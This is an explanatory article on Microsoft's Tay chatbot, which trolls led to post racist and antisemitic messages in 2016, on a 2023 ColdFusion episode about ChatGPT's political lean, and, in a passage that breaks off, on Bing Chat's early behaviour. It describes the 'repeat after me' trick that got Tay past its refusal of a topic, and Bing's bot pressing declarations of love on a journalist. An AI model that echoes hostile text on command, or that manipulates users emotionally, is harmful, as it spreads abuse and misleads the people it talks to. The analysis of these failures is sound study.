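# ColdFusion's account of Microsoft's Tay chatbot

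## Microsoft's Tay chatbot and its sixteen hours on Twitter

Dagogo Altraide, from Perth, Australia, makes and narrates ColdFusion, a YouTube documentary channel on technology and business. It had more than 1.3 million subscribers when he spoke to Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires* (2017). In February 2023 he released an episode on ChatGPT's political bias and the erratic behaviour of the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The episode includes a brief account of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had gone wrong in public seven years earlier.

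Microsoft released Tay, an experimental English-language chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company withdrew it about sixteen hours later, after users got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages.

### A chatbot that would keep learning

A chatbot is a computer program that people hold a conversation with, usually by typing. Early chatbots followed scripts. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one called Eliza in the 1960s. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), Eliza picked out the most important keywords in a user's message, identified the context around them, and applied a rule to rephrase the message as a reply. If someone mentioned family problems, Eliza would invite them to say more. Users' messages did not change the rules, so Eliza did not learn from its conversations.

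Later developers turned to machine learning. Instead of writing every rule by hand, they give a program many examples, and it extracts patterns from them. This training can end before release, in which case users may coax strange replies out of the program, but what they type does not affect the replies other people get. Training can also continue after release. The program then learns from its users, because what they type becomes new training material and shapes its later replies to other people. Echoing, in which a program repeats a sentence because someone told it to, requires no learning.

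Microsoft intended Tay to learn from users. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft's engineers first trained the program on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, which gave it a basic command of language. They then planned to let it pick up further patterns from its conversations online. Tay's official website, which the fact-checking site Snopes quoted, advertised this: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." On launch day, Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. That kind of learning could change the replies one user sees without affecting anyone else's.

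It is much less clear how the program learned. Vanian noted that Microsoft gave no details of the techniques. Neff and Nagy describe a system that stored conversational situations, searched them during a chat and ranked the possible answers, as did Xiaoice, the earlier Chinese chatbot on whose technology Microsoft based Tay. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) go further in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, saying that every new conversation went into a database and the model retrained itself on each one. But they cite Neff and Nagy, who state that explaining Tay's inner workings was not their goal. Constant retraining is a reasonable guess at what Microsoft's promise meant, though it is undocumented.

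Staff from Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team built Tay. The name stood for "thinking about you", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study. Officially the project was research into "conversational understanding", though a Microsoft researcher who worked on it also described it as entertainment. It was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom the website called the country's main users of mobile chat services.

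Tay's persona matched that audience. It wrote like a flippant 19-year-old American girl, with slang, emojis and animated images, and its profile advertised "zero chill". It could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play Two Truths and a Lie and comment on selfies. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes the two features that turned out to matter most. One was a game in which a user typed "repeat after me" and Tay posted whatever followed. The other circled a face in a photograph and put a caption over it.

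In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft described preparing Tay for release with "a lot of filtering", user studies with varied groups, and stress tests under a range of conditions. Some of that filtering was visible from outside the company, as Tay had prepared responses for certain sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014.

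### 23 March 2016

According to the timeline in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, Tay sent its first tweet at 8:14 a.m., apparently US Eastern time. It was a drawn-out "hello world" with a globe in place of a letter. People could also reach the bot on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay was harmless in its first hours. It bantered, made weak jokes, and told a user who asked who had created it that a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab were what the user would call its parents.

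At about 2 pm Eastern, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a long record of pranks and deliberate offence. The thread drew 315 replies. Users sent the bot far-right slogans and in-jokes, then posted screenshots of its responses in the thread.

The best reconstruction of that afternoon comes from a blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), whose author went through the 4chan threads within days. The blog puts the first thread at 11 am, which agrees with Know Your Meme if that time is Pacific. According to the blog, 4chan users spent several hours trying things more or less at random and showed no knowledge of how Tay worked. Then, at about 4:50 pm Pacific, a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me". Five minutes later, just before 8 pm Eastern, someone posted instructions on /pol/ with an example showing that the trick worked. This was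 nearly twelve hours after launch and a little over four hours before the end of Tay's run.

BuzzFeed News reported that one user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then typed "repeat after me" and got Tay to make the remark. Members of 8chan, a similar forum, also used the method, and others joined in as word spread that the bot would post almost anything on request.

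The offensive posts fell into a few recognisable kinds:

- **Antisemitism and praise of Nazism.** Tay denied the Holocaust, endorsed Hitler and, at a user's request, repeated a well-known white supremacist pledge. The captioning trick put an admiring label on a photograph of Hitler.
- **Racism.** The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a call for genocide that used slurs for Black and Jewish people.
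- **Abuse of women.** Some of it was general, such as a tweet wishing death on feminists. Some had a named target. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported a sexual insult aimed at Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already endured a great deal of online harassment.
- **Conspiracy theories.** Tay blamed President Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and called the Moon landings a hoax.

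Tay also wrote offensive posts without being told to repeat them. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that when its writer mildly complained that Tay had failed to choose between two pop singers, Tay replied with a crude remark about rape and Taylor Swift.

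Retellings tend to compress the timeline. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from calling humans super cool to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times printed beside those two tweets in their own article are nearly twelve and a half hours apart. The printed times also run to 11:45 am on 24 March, hours after Tay went offline, so they must come from a clock well ahead of American time. Only a clock about twelve hours ahead of Eastern fits both the launch and the shutdown. If that is right, the friendly tweet came 18 minutes after launch and the one about hating everybody came at about 9 pm Eastern. The tweet about feminists and one declaring that Hitler had been right came at 11:41 and 11:45 pm, in roughly the last half hour before the shutdown. So several of the most notorious posts came late, after the instructions had gone up on 4chan, although IEEE Spectrum dates the first highly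 offensive tweets to a few hours after launch.

Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets, and they may also have intervened in its conversations. Tay at first gave a friendly answer about Gamergate, the online campaign that had targeted Quinn, but later sent almost identical replies condemning it and affirming that all genders are equal. The Washington Post took these replies as a sign that the team was correcting the bot by hand, while Exploring Possibility Space attributed them to a rule that had been there all along. Some users protested the apparent editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

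The deletions also left a patchy record. Much of what survives is screenshots, many of which the trolls took and shared. The blog's author pointed out that a screenshot of a single tweet does not show whether the words "repeat after me" came just before it.

Tay signed off shortly after midnight with a cheerful message about needing sleep after so many conversations. By then, or soon after, its account had more than 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review. That is about 100 tweets a minute over sixteen hours, too many for anyone to read individually as they went out. IEEE Spectrum puts the total at more than 95,000, and Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 on the account at the end of April, a gap that Microsoft's deletions may explain. The proportion of offensive tweets is less clear, as IEEE Spectrum calls it "troubling" without giving a figure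 and the press reports rely on individual examples.

### The apology and the accidental return

Microsoft first responded publicly on 24 March, telling reporters that Tay was a machine learning project, that some of its responses were inappropriate as it learned, and that the team was making adjustments. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, issued a fuller statement on 25 March. He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what happened, which he blamed on a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability he did not name. He added that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

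Tay began posting again by mistake five days later, early on 30 March, and soon got stuck in a loop, as Meyer (2016) described in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*. It replied to itself and several other accounts with the same line, "You are too fast, please take a rest", several times a second. The messages flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, a number that had roughly quadrupled since the first day. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate of the original run.

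Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police but did not repeat the racist abuse. Exploring Possibility Space speculated that morning that somebody had hacked the account. Microsoft said it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing. The company took the bot down again and had made its account private by 31 March. Microsoft never reopened Tay to the public, and in December 2016 it released a more heavily filtered successor, Zo.

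## What ColdFusion has said about Tay

Altraide brought up Tay in "ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem", an 18-minute episode released on 20 February 2023 (YouTube ID ce616lsed9Y), almost seven years after the chatbot went offline. The episode's official description, as reproduced on TheTVDB (*ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem*, 2023), does not mention Tay.

The only detailed account of the episode is Video Highlight's *ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem*, a machine-generated summary. No transcript has been found, so the summary's wording may not be Altraide's. Some of its errors look like misheard speech, such as "political quips" for a well-known political quiz and "Kevin Roos" for the journalist Kevin Roose, which suggests that the software worked from the audio. If so, the summary is probably fairly reliable about which topics came up and in what order, but not about exact wording.

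### The case that ChatGPT leans left

The episode was ColdFusion's third in a row about AI. Two weeks earlier, the channel had covered Google's alarm at ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next.

Altraide worried that if chatbots replaced search engines for most people and their answers leaned one way, other points of view would become invisible. A conventional search engine returns a list of pages that the reader can compare, while a chatbot returns a single synthesised answer. The concern was no longer hypothetical, because Microsoft had just built an upgraded version of ChatGPT into Bing.

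His first examples were of discrimination. When asked for a way to score the risk posed by airline passengers, ChatGPT had written a formula that raised the score of anyone who came from or had visited Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan or North Korea. In other code, it had treated being white and male as the mark of a good scientist.

Altraide then turned to bias in the other direction, citing the Daily Mail, a British newspaper. It reported that ChatGPT mostly refused to joke about women and minorities, and that it praised Democratic politicians but refused to do the same for Republicans. James Joyner, a professor of security studies, went through the Mail's examples in Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?* and tried one himself. He got much the same answer as the newspaper to a question about women, and a quite different one when he changed "women" to "men". This was one informal trial, but it changed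 only the group named in the question.

These examples involve two meanings of "bias". The passenger formula treats some people worse than others, while the refusals favour one political side. A chatbot can be biased in both ways, and fixing one may not fix the other. Altraide seems to have moved from the first to the second without distinguishing them, and spent most of his time on the second.

Altraide's main evidence that ChatGPT had a political lean was its results on four quizzes. These almost certainly come from Rozado (2022), *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. David Rozado, an academic researcher, gave ChatGPT four political orientation tests, and all four classified its answers as left-leaning. ChatGPT opposed the death penalty and supported abortion rights, a minimum wage, immigration and environmental regulation.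 It also favoured cutting military funding and judged that "religion is dispensable for moral behavior", a phrase that appears word for word in the summary of the episode. The summary does not name Rozado, though Altraide may have credited him on screen. It also differs on one of the quizzes, listing the "political coordinates test" instead of the Political Spectrum Quiz that Rozado used.

### How well the quizzes support it

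The results were more than two months old when the episode came out. The Decoder reported that when Rozado repeated the four tests about two weeks after the first round, ChatGPT's answers had moved towards the centre on three of them. Rozado suspected that OpenAI had changed something. The summary includes only the original finding, so viewers may have heard about a version of ChatGPT that no longer existed. However, when Rozado later gave ChatGPT 15 tests for *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), 14 of them still rated its answers left-leaning.

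A harder problem is what such quizzes measure. The Political Compass Test asks for a level of agreement with each of 62 statements, and Pew Research's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions. Neither leaves much room for an answer like "it depends" or "I would rather not say". In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT 62 political questions directly. The free version declined to give an opinion on 33 and answered 24 outright. When they forced it to choose from a list of options, it gave opinions much more often. They were criticising a different study, which had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT. Rozado did test ChatGPT, so that criticism does not apply to his work, but the one about multiple choice does.

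This matters especially for Altraide's argument because people who use a chatbot for search type ordinary questions and don't ask it to rate its agreement with 62 propositions. A lean that appears mainly in forced-choice tests might hardly reach them, or it might reach them more subtly, through what an answer includes and leaves out, which no quiz would detect.

Researchers have since become more careful about the method. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used both the Political Compass and the Pew quiz on later chatbots, but called such tests "an imperfect proxy". Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* acknowledged that the tests have calibration biases, so a quiz may put its centre in the wrong place. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT's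 values did not match those of the average American. Altraide's broad claim has therefore held up reasonably well, though the four quizzes supported it only weakly.

### Where the lean might come from

Altraide offered two explanations, both of which appear in Rozado's article. The first is that much of the training text comes from news outlets, universities and social media, where, on this account, most of the staff lean left, and the model picked up their views. The second is that human raters with a shared outlook could have passed it on when they scored ChatGPT's draft answers during training, because OpenAI used the scores to adjust the model. Rozado credited this second idea to another researcher, Álvaro Barbero Jiménez.

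Rozado was tentative about both. He thought the first was the most likely, but wrote only that it was "conceivable" that the politics of people in these institutions had influenced the text they produced. The summary states as fact that ChatGPT echoes the views of the institutions it learned from. It also cites "eight studies" as evidence that the institutions lean left. Rozado's article has eight links at that point, but not all lead to studies. Two are New York Post and Fox News stories about Twitter employees' political donations, and another is a student newspaper's report of a faculty survey. They are evidence about the people who work in these institutions, and none of them examines what ChatGPT learned from.

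Altraide then gave a commercial explanation for ChatGPT's answers on politics, race and gender. OpenAI had started selling a $20-a-month subscription and wanted large corporate clients, who would not want a chatbot in their products to draw them into a culture war. He argued that left-wing positions suit the public image of American companies, so the answers were what one would expect from a company trying to make as much money as possible.

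The economist Tyler Cowen had made a related point in Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), describing the chatbot as "controversy minimizing", partly for business reasons. This explains ChatGPT's refusals better than it explains the quiz results. A company that only wanted to avoid controversy would want its chatbot to give no opinion on the military budget, but ChatGPT answered that it should be cut. Altraide's version also explains the opinions, but only if left-wing opinions are good for business, and the summary contains little evidence for that beyond the remark that corporate activism had been lucrative.

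### Tay's place in the episode

Tay comes up later in the episode, in a part about the "spooky side" of AI. Altraide described how Roose had tested the new Bing chatbot and found it moody, needy and prone to declaring its love. He added a similar experience from the YouTube channel AI Explained. The summary then covers Tay in one sentence: in 2016 trolls persuaded Microsoft's chatbot to make offensive statements, and it was removed within a day. The next item is about factual errors by other chatbots, including Google's LaMDA.

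Altraide used Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, as a precedent for the strange public behaviour of the company's new one. As far as the summary shows, he did not use Tay in his argument about political bias. It would have fitted badly there because its notorious posts expressed far-right views, the opposite of the lean he saw in ChatGPT, and users had deliberately provoked them.

Journalists writing about ChatGPT that month used Tay differently, to explain why ChatGPT avoids charged topics. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) said OpenAI was trying to avoid a repeat of 2016, and one critic in the article replied that the company had "overcorrected". In the Daily Mail article that Joyner discussed, Rehan Haque, the chief executive of metatalent.ai, thought ChatGPT's answers on politics, race and sex probably resulted from efforts to keep it from being offensive. The Mail gave Tay as the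 example of what those efforts were meant to prevent.

Altraide's sentence on Tay may well have come from the Mail. He cited the newspaper elsewhere in the episode, and its passage on Tay also describes trolls who "persuaded" the bot and a shutdown within 24 hours. But the story is so short that two people could easily tell it in the same words. If Altraide did draw on the passage, he used it for a different purpose than the Mail, which used Tay to help explain why ChatGPT is so cautious. Altraide attributed that caution to OpenAI's wish for profit and discussed Tay in the section on Bing. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot that praises Hitler would also hurt profits, but the summary does not connect them.

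The sentence is historically accurate but gives very little detail. The summary omits the "repeat after me" game and Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter as people chatted with it. "Persuaded" is also an odd word for much of what happened, because Tay was often just repeating text on command. The word and the passage's heading, "A Cautionary Tale", may have come from Altraide, the Mail or the software. Nothing in the summary explains what the caution is.

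### The remedies

On possible remedies, Altraide said that OpenAI was working to make ChatGPT's default behaviour more neutral and to let users adjust it within broad limits. He probably drew this from a post that OpenAI had just published on how AI systems should behave. The post was one of the efforts at reassurance that Mollman (2023) covered in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Altraide accepted that all humans are biased, but argued that a system that may become the gateway to the whole internet should be as neutral as possible. Rozado had asked for something narrower, namely neutrality on most questions of value, where people can lawfully disagree, and accuracy on questions of fact.

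Altraide proposed that AI companies open their training data and methods to independent review and take more care about where their data comes from. He admitted that the second would be hard to do, and ended by asking viewers for ideas.

Open review is the stronger proposal. Rozado could only infer the causes of the lean from ChatGPT's answers, whereas a reviewer with access to the training text and the raters' scores could look for them directly. Choosing sources more carefully requires someone to decide what a balanced collection looks like, and that person will also have political views. Neither proposal does much about OpenAI's commercial incentive to give the kind of answers its clients prefer, whatever the training data contains.

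The proposals are even less relevant to Tay. Independent reviewers could have read all the text Microsoft used to prepare it without seeing what Twitter users would type that afternoon.

### Other ColdFusion episodes

Altraide had covered a strange chatbot before, in a 13-minute episode released on 19 June 2022 about LaMDA, a Google language model that two of the company's engineers believed might be sentient. The description in TheTVDB's *Did Google's A.I. Just Become Sentient?* (2022) says "The answer is no" to the question of whether an AI can think and feel. It adds that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, "looks like it's been conquered". The description therefore separates sounding human from having a mind, a distinction that also applies to the Bing chatbot that professed love and to Tay, which trolls "persuaded". The description does not mention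 Tay, and there is no sign that the episode did.

No 2016 ColdFusion episode about Tay has been found, nor any discussion of it in Altraide's book *New Thinking* or in his later episodes. The lack of evidence for a 2016 episode is the least conclusive, because the episode list in TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020) starts in January 2017, ten months after Tay's launch. For later years, mostly only episode titles are available. Several titles in TheTVDB's *Season 2025* (2020) concern AI failures, including "Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong". Such an episode could include a line about Tay without mentioning it in the title, as the February 2023 episode did.

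## Who or what was to blame for Tay's posts

ColdFusion blames trolls in its one sentence on Tay, and Microsoft mostly did too. Others who looked at the same tweets in March 2016 blamed the company's designers, Twitter, or the internet in general. Much of the disagreement depends on whether Tay learned its abuse from users or mostly repeated words they had dictated.

### Microsoft's explanation

In his apology, Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about one specific attack, and that a "subset of people" had exploited this oversight. His account implied that the approach was sound apart from one narrow flaw. As evidence, Lee cited Xiaoice, which Microsoft had released in China in 2014. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes his claim that some 40 million people were using it. BuzzFeed News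 added that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan and had seen nothing like Tay's posts there either.

The 4chan threads support part of the story. Once someone had posted the instructions for "repeat after me", any reader could make Tay repeat whatever they typed. In the hours before that, users were trying things more or less at random, so "coordinated" is too strong a word for that period.

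The Xiaoice comparison is weaker than it looks. The journalist Peter Bright, quoted by the Markkula Center, pointed out that Chinese censors delete forbidden posts and that users restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts. He wrote that nobody could have taught Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the messages would have disappeared. Lui (2016) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that Microsoft admitted in November 2016 to filtering the bot itself, without saying whether the topics were political. Xiaoice had been dodging questions about Tiananmen, and when a user asked about toppling the Communist Party, it asked whether the user thought it was stupid enough to answer and be screenshotted.

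That admission came eight months after Tay, so the filters may have been tighter by then. Still, Xiaoice differed from Tay in its users, its censors and probably its filters, and nobody has established whether it had an echo command, so its clean record doesn't show that the attack caused Tay's posts. Japan is a better comparison because it has no censorship like China's, but BuzzFeed News mentions it in only half a sentence.

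### The case against the designers

Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that any design team in 2016 should ask "how could this be used to hurt someone", and that a team that didn't ask this had failed. As IEEE Spectrum summarises the argument, Twitter was full of abusive language, so a bot that learned to speak there would learn some of it, and Microsoft should have planned for that.

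Caroline Sinders (2016) similarly argued in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw". She had designed and tested software for building chatbots, and she regarded attempts to break chatbots as normal, like running into walls in video games to find glitches. Designers can therefore expect someone to find the worst thing a bot can do, even if users are only curious and not malicious.

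NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes a precedent, the 2014 game Bot or Not?, in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. As for the platform, Rivas and colleagues note that Twitter's chief executive conceded in 2015 that the company was bad at dealing with abuse and trolls.

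Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, listed the obvious remedies in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016). Microsoft could have given Tay a list of terms to avoid, stopped it from learning from any single user, kept newly learned material out of its public tweets, or had a person check what it posted. Only the last was impractical, because Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute.

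In Microsoft's defence, Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) argued that nobody can program in every rule of politeness, because the rules vary with the situation and the culture and change over time. Restricting what a system learns might also stop it from learning good things. This is a reasonable defence of a program that went wrong by learning, but not of the "repeat after me" function, which Microsoft could have switched off without programming in any rules of politeness.

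### Tay as a mirror

A third group thought that Tay had simply reflected the people around it. In Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called it a case of "garbage in, garbage out". This explanation is appealing because it requires neither a conspiracy nor a programming error. A program that learns language from people will learn what they say, and Microsoft had Tay learn on Twitter, a platform notorious for harassment. Rivas and colleagues even call the outcome "certain" there, and suggest that Tay might have done better on more closely moderated sites, such as GitHub or Stack Overflow.

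Even if Tay learned all this from its users, people who set out to make a bot praise Hitler are not a fair sample of Twitter. The Markkula Center complained that many news stories left out the deliberate pollution and judged online conversation in general by Tay. New America accepts the comparison to a mirror but calls the image "profoundly mediated", since Microsoft chose the training text, the platform and the filters. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made a scheduling assistant, likewise told Wired that Microsoft had made all these choices.

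How much Tay learned from users affects some explanations more than others. If Tay mostly repeated what users told it to say, the general tone of Twitter had little to do with its posts, and Microsoft was right to look for a specific vulnerability. If it mostly learned from their messages, fixing one vulnerability would not have solved the problem, and the explanation that Tay mirrored Twitter becomes much more plausible. Quinn's criticism holds in both cases, because strangers can easily use either kind of bot against someone.

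### A dictated post

In the exchange that BuzzFeed News documented, Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark until the user typed "repeat after me". The post is good evidence that Tay's design included some means of declining the topic and that the echo command bypassed it. Because the words were the user's, the post is not evidence about what Tay had learned, what was in its training data or what Twitter was like that afternoon.

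It is unclear whether the dictated words stayed in the system. Rivas and colleagues say that Tay would "learn" a phrase it had parroted and add it to its vocabulary, but they give no example. BuzzFeed News likewise says that Tay absorbed hate speech and eventually produced it unprompted, but in the exchanges the article describes, users told Tay what to say or played the captioning game with it. Russell Thomas, the doctoral student behind Exploring Possibility Space, at first believed that Tay could reuse dictated text in later conversations. He looked for cases, found none, and withdrew the claim on the same page.

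The claim was later repeated in the computer security literature. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, part of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, classifies Tay as a case of data poisoning, which means planting material in a system's training data to change its behaviour. Its listed source is Lee's apology, in which he blamed a vulnerability without saying what it was. PromptRiskDB, a later catalogue, adds that the attackers skewed Tay's dataset using the "repeat after me" command. That may be true, but demonstrating it would require an example of Tay later repeating a dictated phrase to a different user without the command, and none of these accounts includes one.

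In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also tried to find the source of the "repeat after me" command. He traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot whose hand-written rules developers had been copying since the 1990s, and inferred that Microsoft had used this or a similar library and neglected to remove an old rule. His evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it returned only an ellipsis, though "repeat this" did produce an echo. A leftover rule is plausible, and would make the failure one of ordinary software testing, but Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code.

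The most forceful argument that echoing explains nearly everything is in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictation, but he described the sample he published as small and non-random. He also explained that users publicised the results by taking a screenshot of only the last line, so that Tay seemed to be speaking for itself. He claimed support from The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), whose reporter had searched Tay's tweets. But The Verge wrote only that "many" of the nastiest ones were copies, and then discussed some that weren't.

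The timing is also a problem for his account. According to Thomas's reconstruction, 4chan users had been baiting Tay for almost six hours before anyone found the command by accident. Any offensive post before then had another source, unless people had already been using the command without leaving a trace.

### An innocent question

Tay's best-known post that nobody dictated called Hitler "the inventor of atheism" in reply to a question about Ricky Gervais's beliefs. According to The Verge, the conversation had been unremarkable until then. Ottenheimer dismissed the reply as an illogical sequence from "an invested attack", but nothing in The Verge's description of the exchange suggests an attack.

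IEEE Spectrum takes the reply as proof that Tay had internalised the trolls' language and was repeating it unprompted. The reply rules out the echo command, but it doesn't show where the association with Hitler came from. There are at least three possibilities.

One explanation, from IEEE Spectrum, is that trolls had been typing about Hitler all day and Tay learned from them. Thomas instead thought Tay's sentence about Gervais looked like the output of a program filling in a pattern from a large body of text. He guessed that asking whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced a line about learning religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". If so, the program had linked some related words without understanding the result.

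The remaining possibility is that Tay's training data was toxic before launch. Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, argued this in *TayAndYou* and said that many of Tay's worst tweets were nearly exact repeats of old ones. He showed one witty reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning after release. One matching pair is weak evidence for "many", and he was guessing about the model like everyone else. But if he was right, Tay was still a mirror of sorts, reflecting text that Microsoft had selected and, by its own description, "modeled, cleaned, and filtered".

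The reply shows that Tay could be offensive without being instructed to, but it doesn't show whether users had made it that way. Asking Tay the same question at 8:15 that morning, before the trolls arrived, would have tested this directly, but there is no record of anyone doing so.

Some posts fall between the two cases. Ethics Unwrapped describes a troll telling Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeting that they had. Tay changed the wording and dropped the "probably", so it wasn't simply repeating the message. It might have learned the claim, or it might have built a reply from the message in front of it, which a chatbot can do without changing what it later tells anyone else. Learning would be much more likely if Tay posted the claim to a different user, but Ethics Unwrapped doesn't say who received it.

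The Verge found other posts that users had not dictated, and these contradicted one another. Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer, but also said it loved feminism. It praised Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, as a hero, but elsewhere denied that she was a real woman. If users had steadily taught Tay hatred, its answers should have moved in one direction. The contradictions look more like the output of a program that picked whatever stored text best fitted the latest message, though this is only an impression without the times of the tweets.

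It is still plausible in principle that a chatbot could learn such behavior from users. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. The developer went through the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user, a check that only Microsoft could make for Tay.

### Prepared answers and missing records

Microsoft had anticipated some trouble. Its staff had written safe replies about the death of Eric Garner, and sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Sinders observed that Microsoft had not done the same for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Tay's early friendly answer about Gamergate supports her on that topic. It also suggests, as The Washington Post thought, that staff added the later condemnations during the day.

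The Garner replies weaken Microsoft's defence because they show that the company knew some subjects were dangerous and had a way of handling them. Leaving out Hitler and the Holocaust was therefore a choice or a lapse. Blocking the word "Hitler" in outgoing tweets would have stopped the Gervais reply, wherever it came from, but it would not have caught everything. New America reports that when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up", which contains no forbidden word. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert cited by MIT Technology Review, suggested also screening the user's message, so that Tay would refuse a question containing "Holocaust". That would have prevented this answer. Hammond objected that such filters only make a bot appear smarter, since Tay had no idea what it was saying, but that lack of understanding is a reason to use more filters.

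Microsoft never publicly identified the vulnerability or the oversight behind it. It described the training material only as public data plus the comedians' contributions, and it published neither the model's design nor a count of how many offensive tweets were dictated. Its explanation also changed. On 24 March it told reporters that Tay's inappropriate responses came "as it learns", which suggests that learning was the cause. In another statement, reproduced in Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016), it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like a reference to the echo command. Lee's later apology gave the cause as an exploited vulnerability. These three explanations can be reconciled, but Microsoft did not explain how.

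On the public evidence, users dictated many of Tay's worst posts, but not all of them. Nobody has shown that Tay learned its abuse from users that day. The popular story that Twitter taught a bot to hate is therefore the least well supported of the three explanations. The criticism of the designers is the best supported, because it holds whatever the missing records would show.

### ColdFusion's version

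According to the summary of his ColdFusion episode, Altraide says trolls persuaded Tay to make offensive statements. His account is closest to Microsoft's explanation, but it places less blame on the company than Lee did. Lee blamed attackers but also accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee them, while the summary's sentence about Tay mentions Microsoft only as the bot's owner.

The sentence therefore leaves out the designers' role, which included the echo command, the patchy list of safe answers, and the decision to release Tay on Twitter. It also doesn't account for the user who asked about Ricky Gervais or the reporter who got a remark about rape after a mild complaint about pop singers, since neither was trying to persuade Tay of anything.

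## Whether Tay is a fair warning about later chatbots

Altraide brought up Tay just after describing the odd behaviour of Bing Chat, which Microsoft had launched on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also discussed Tay that month on the podcast *Hard Fork*. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that after Tay the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid making similar mistakes. Bing Chat's first two weeks gave people reason to doubt that Microsoft had solved them.

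### Bing Chat's first ten days

The best-known incident was a two-hour chat on the evening of 14 February, which Roose (2023) described in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. It began normally, with the bot declining to show him its rules. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people repress, and asked the bot to imagine its own and to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive, though the transcript shows that it first said, "This is just an experiment."

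So far, Roose had more or less prompted the responses he got. But after about an hour, the bot told him that its name was really Sydney and that it loved him. He tried to change the subject, and it insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then declared its love again.

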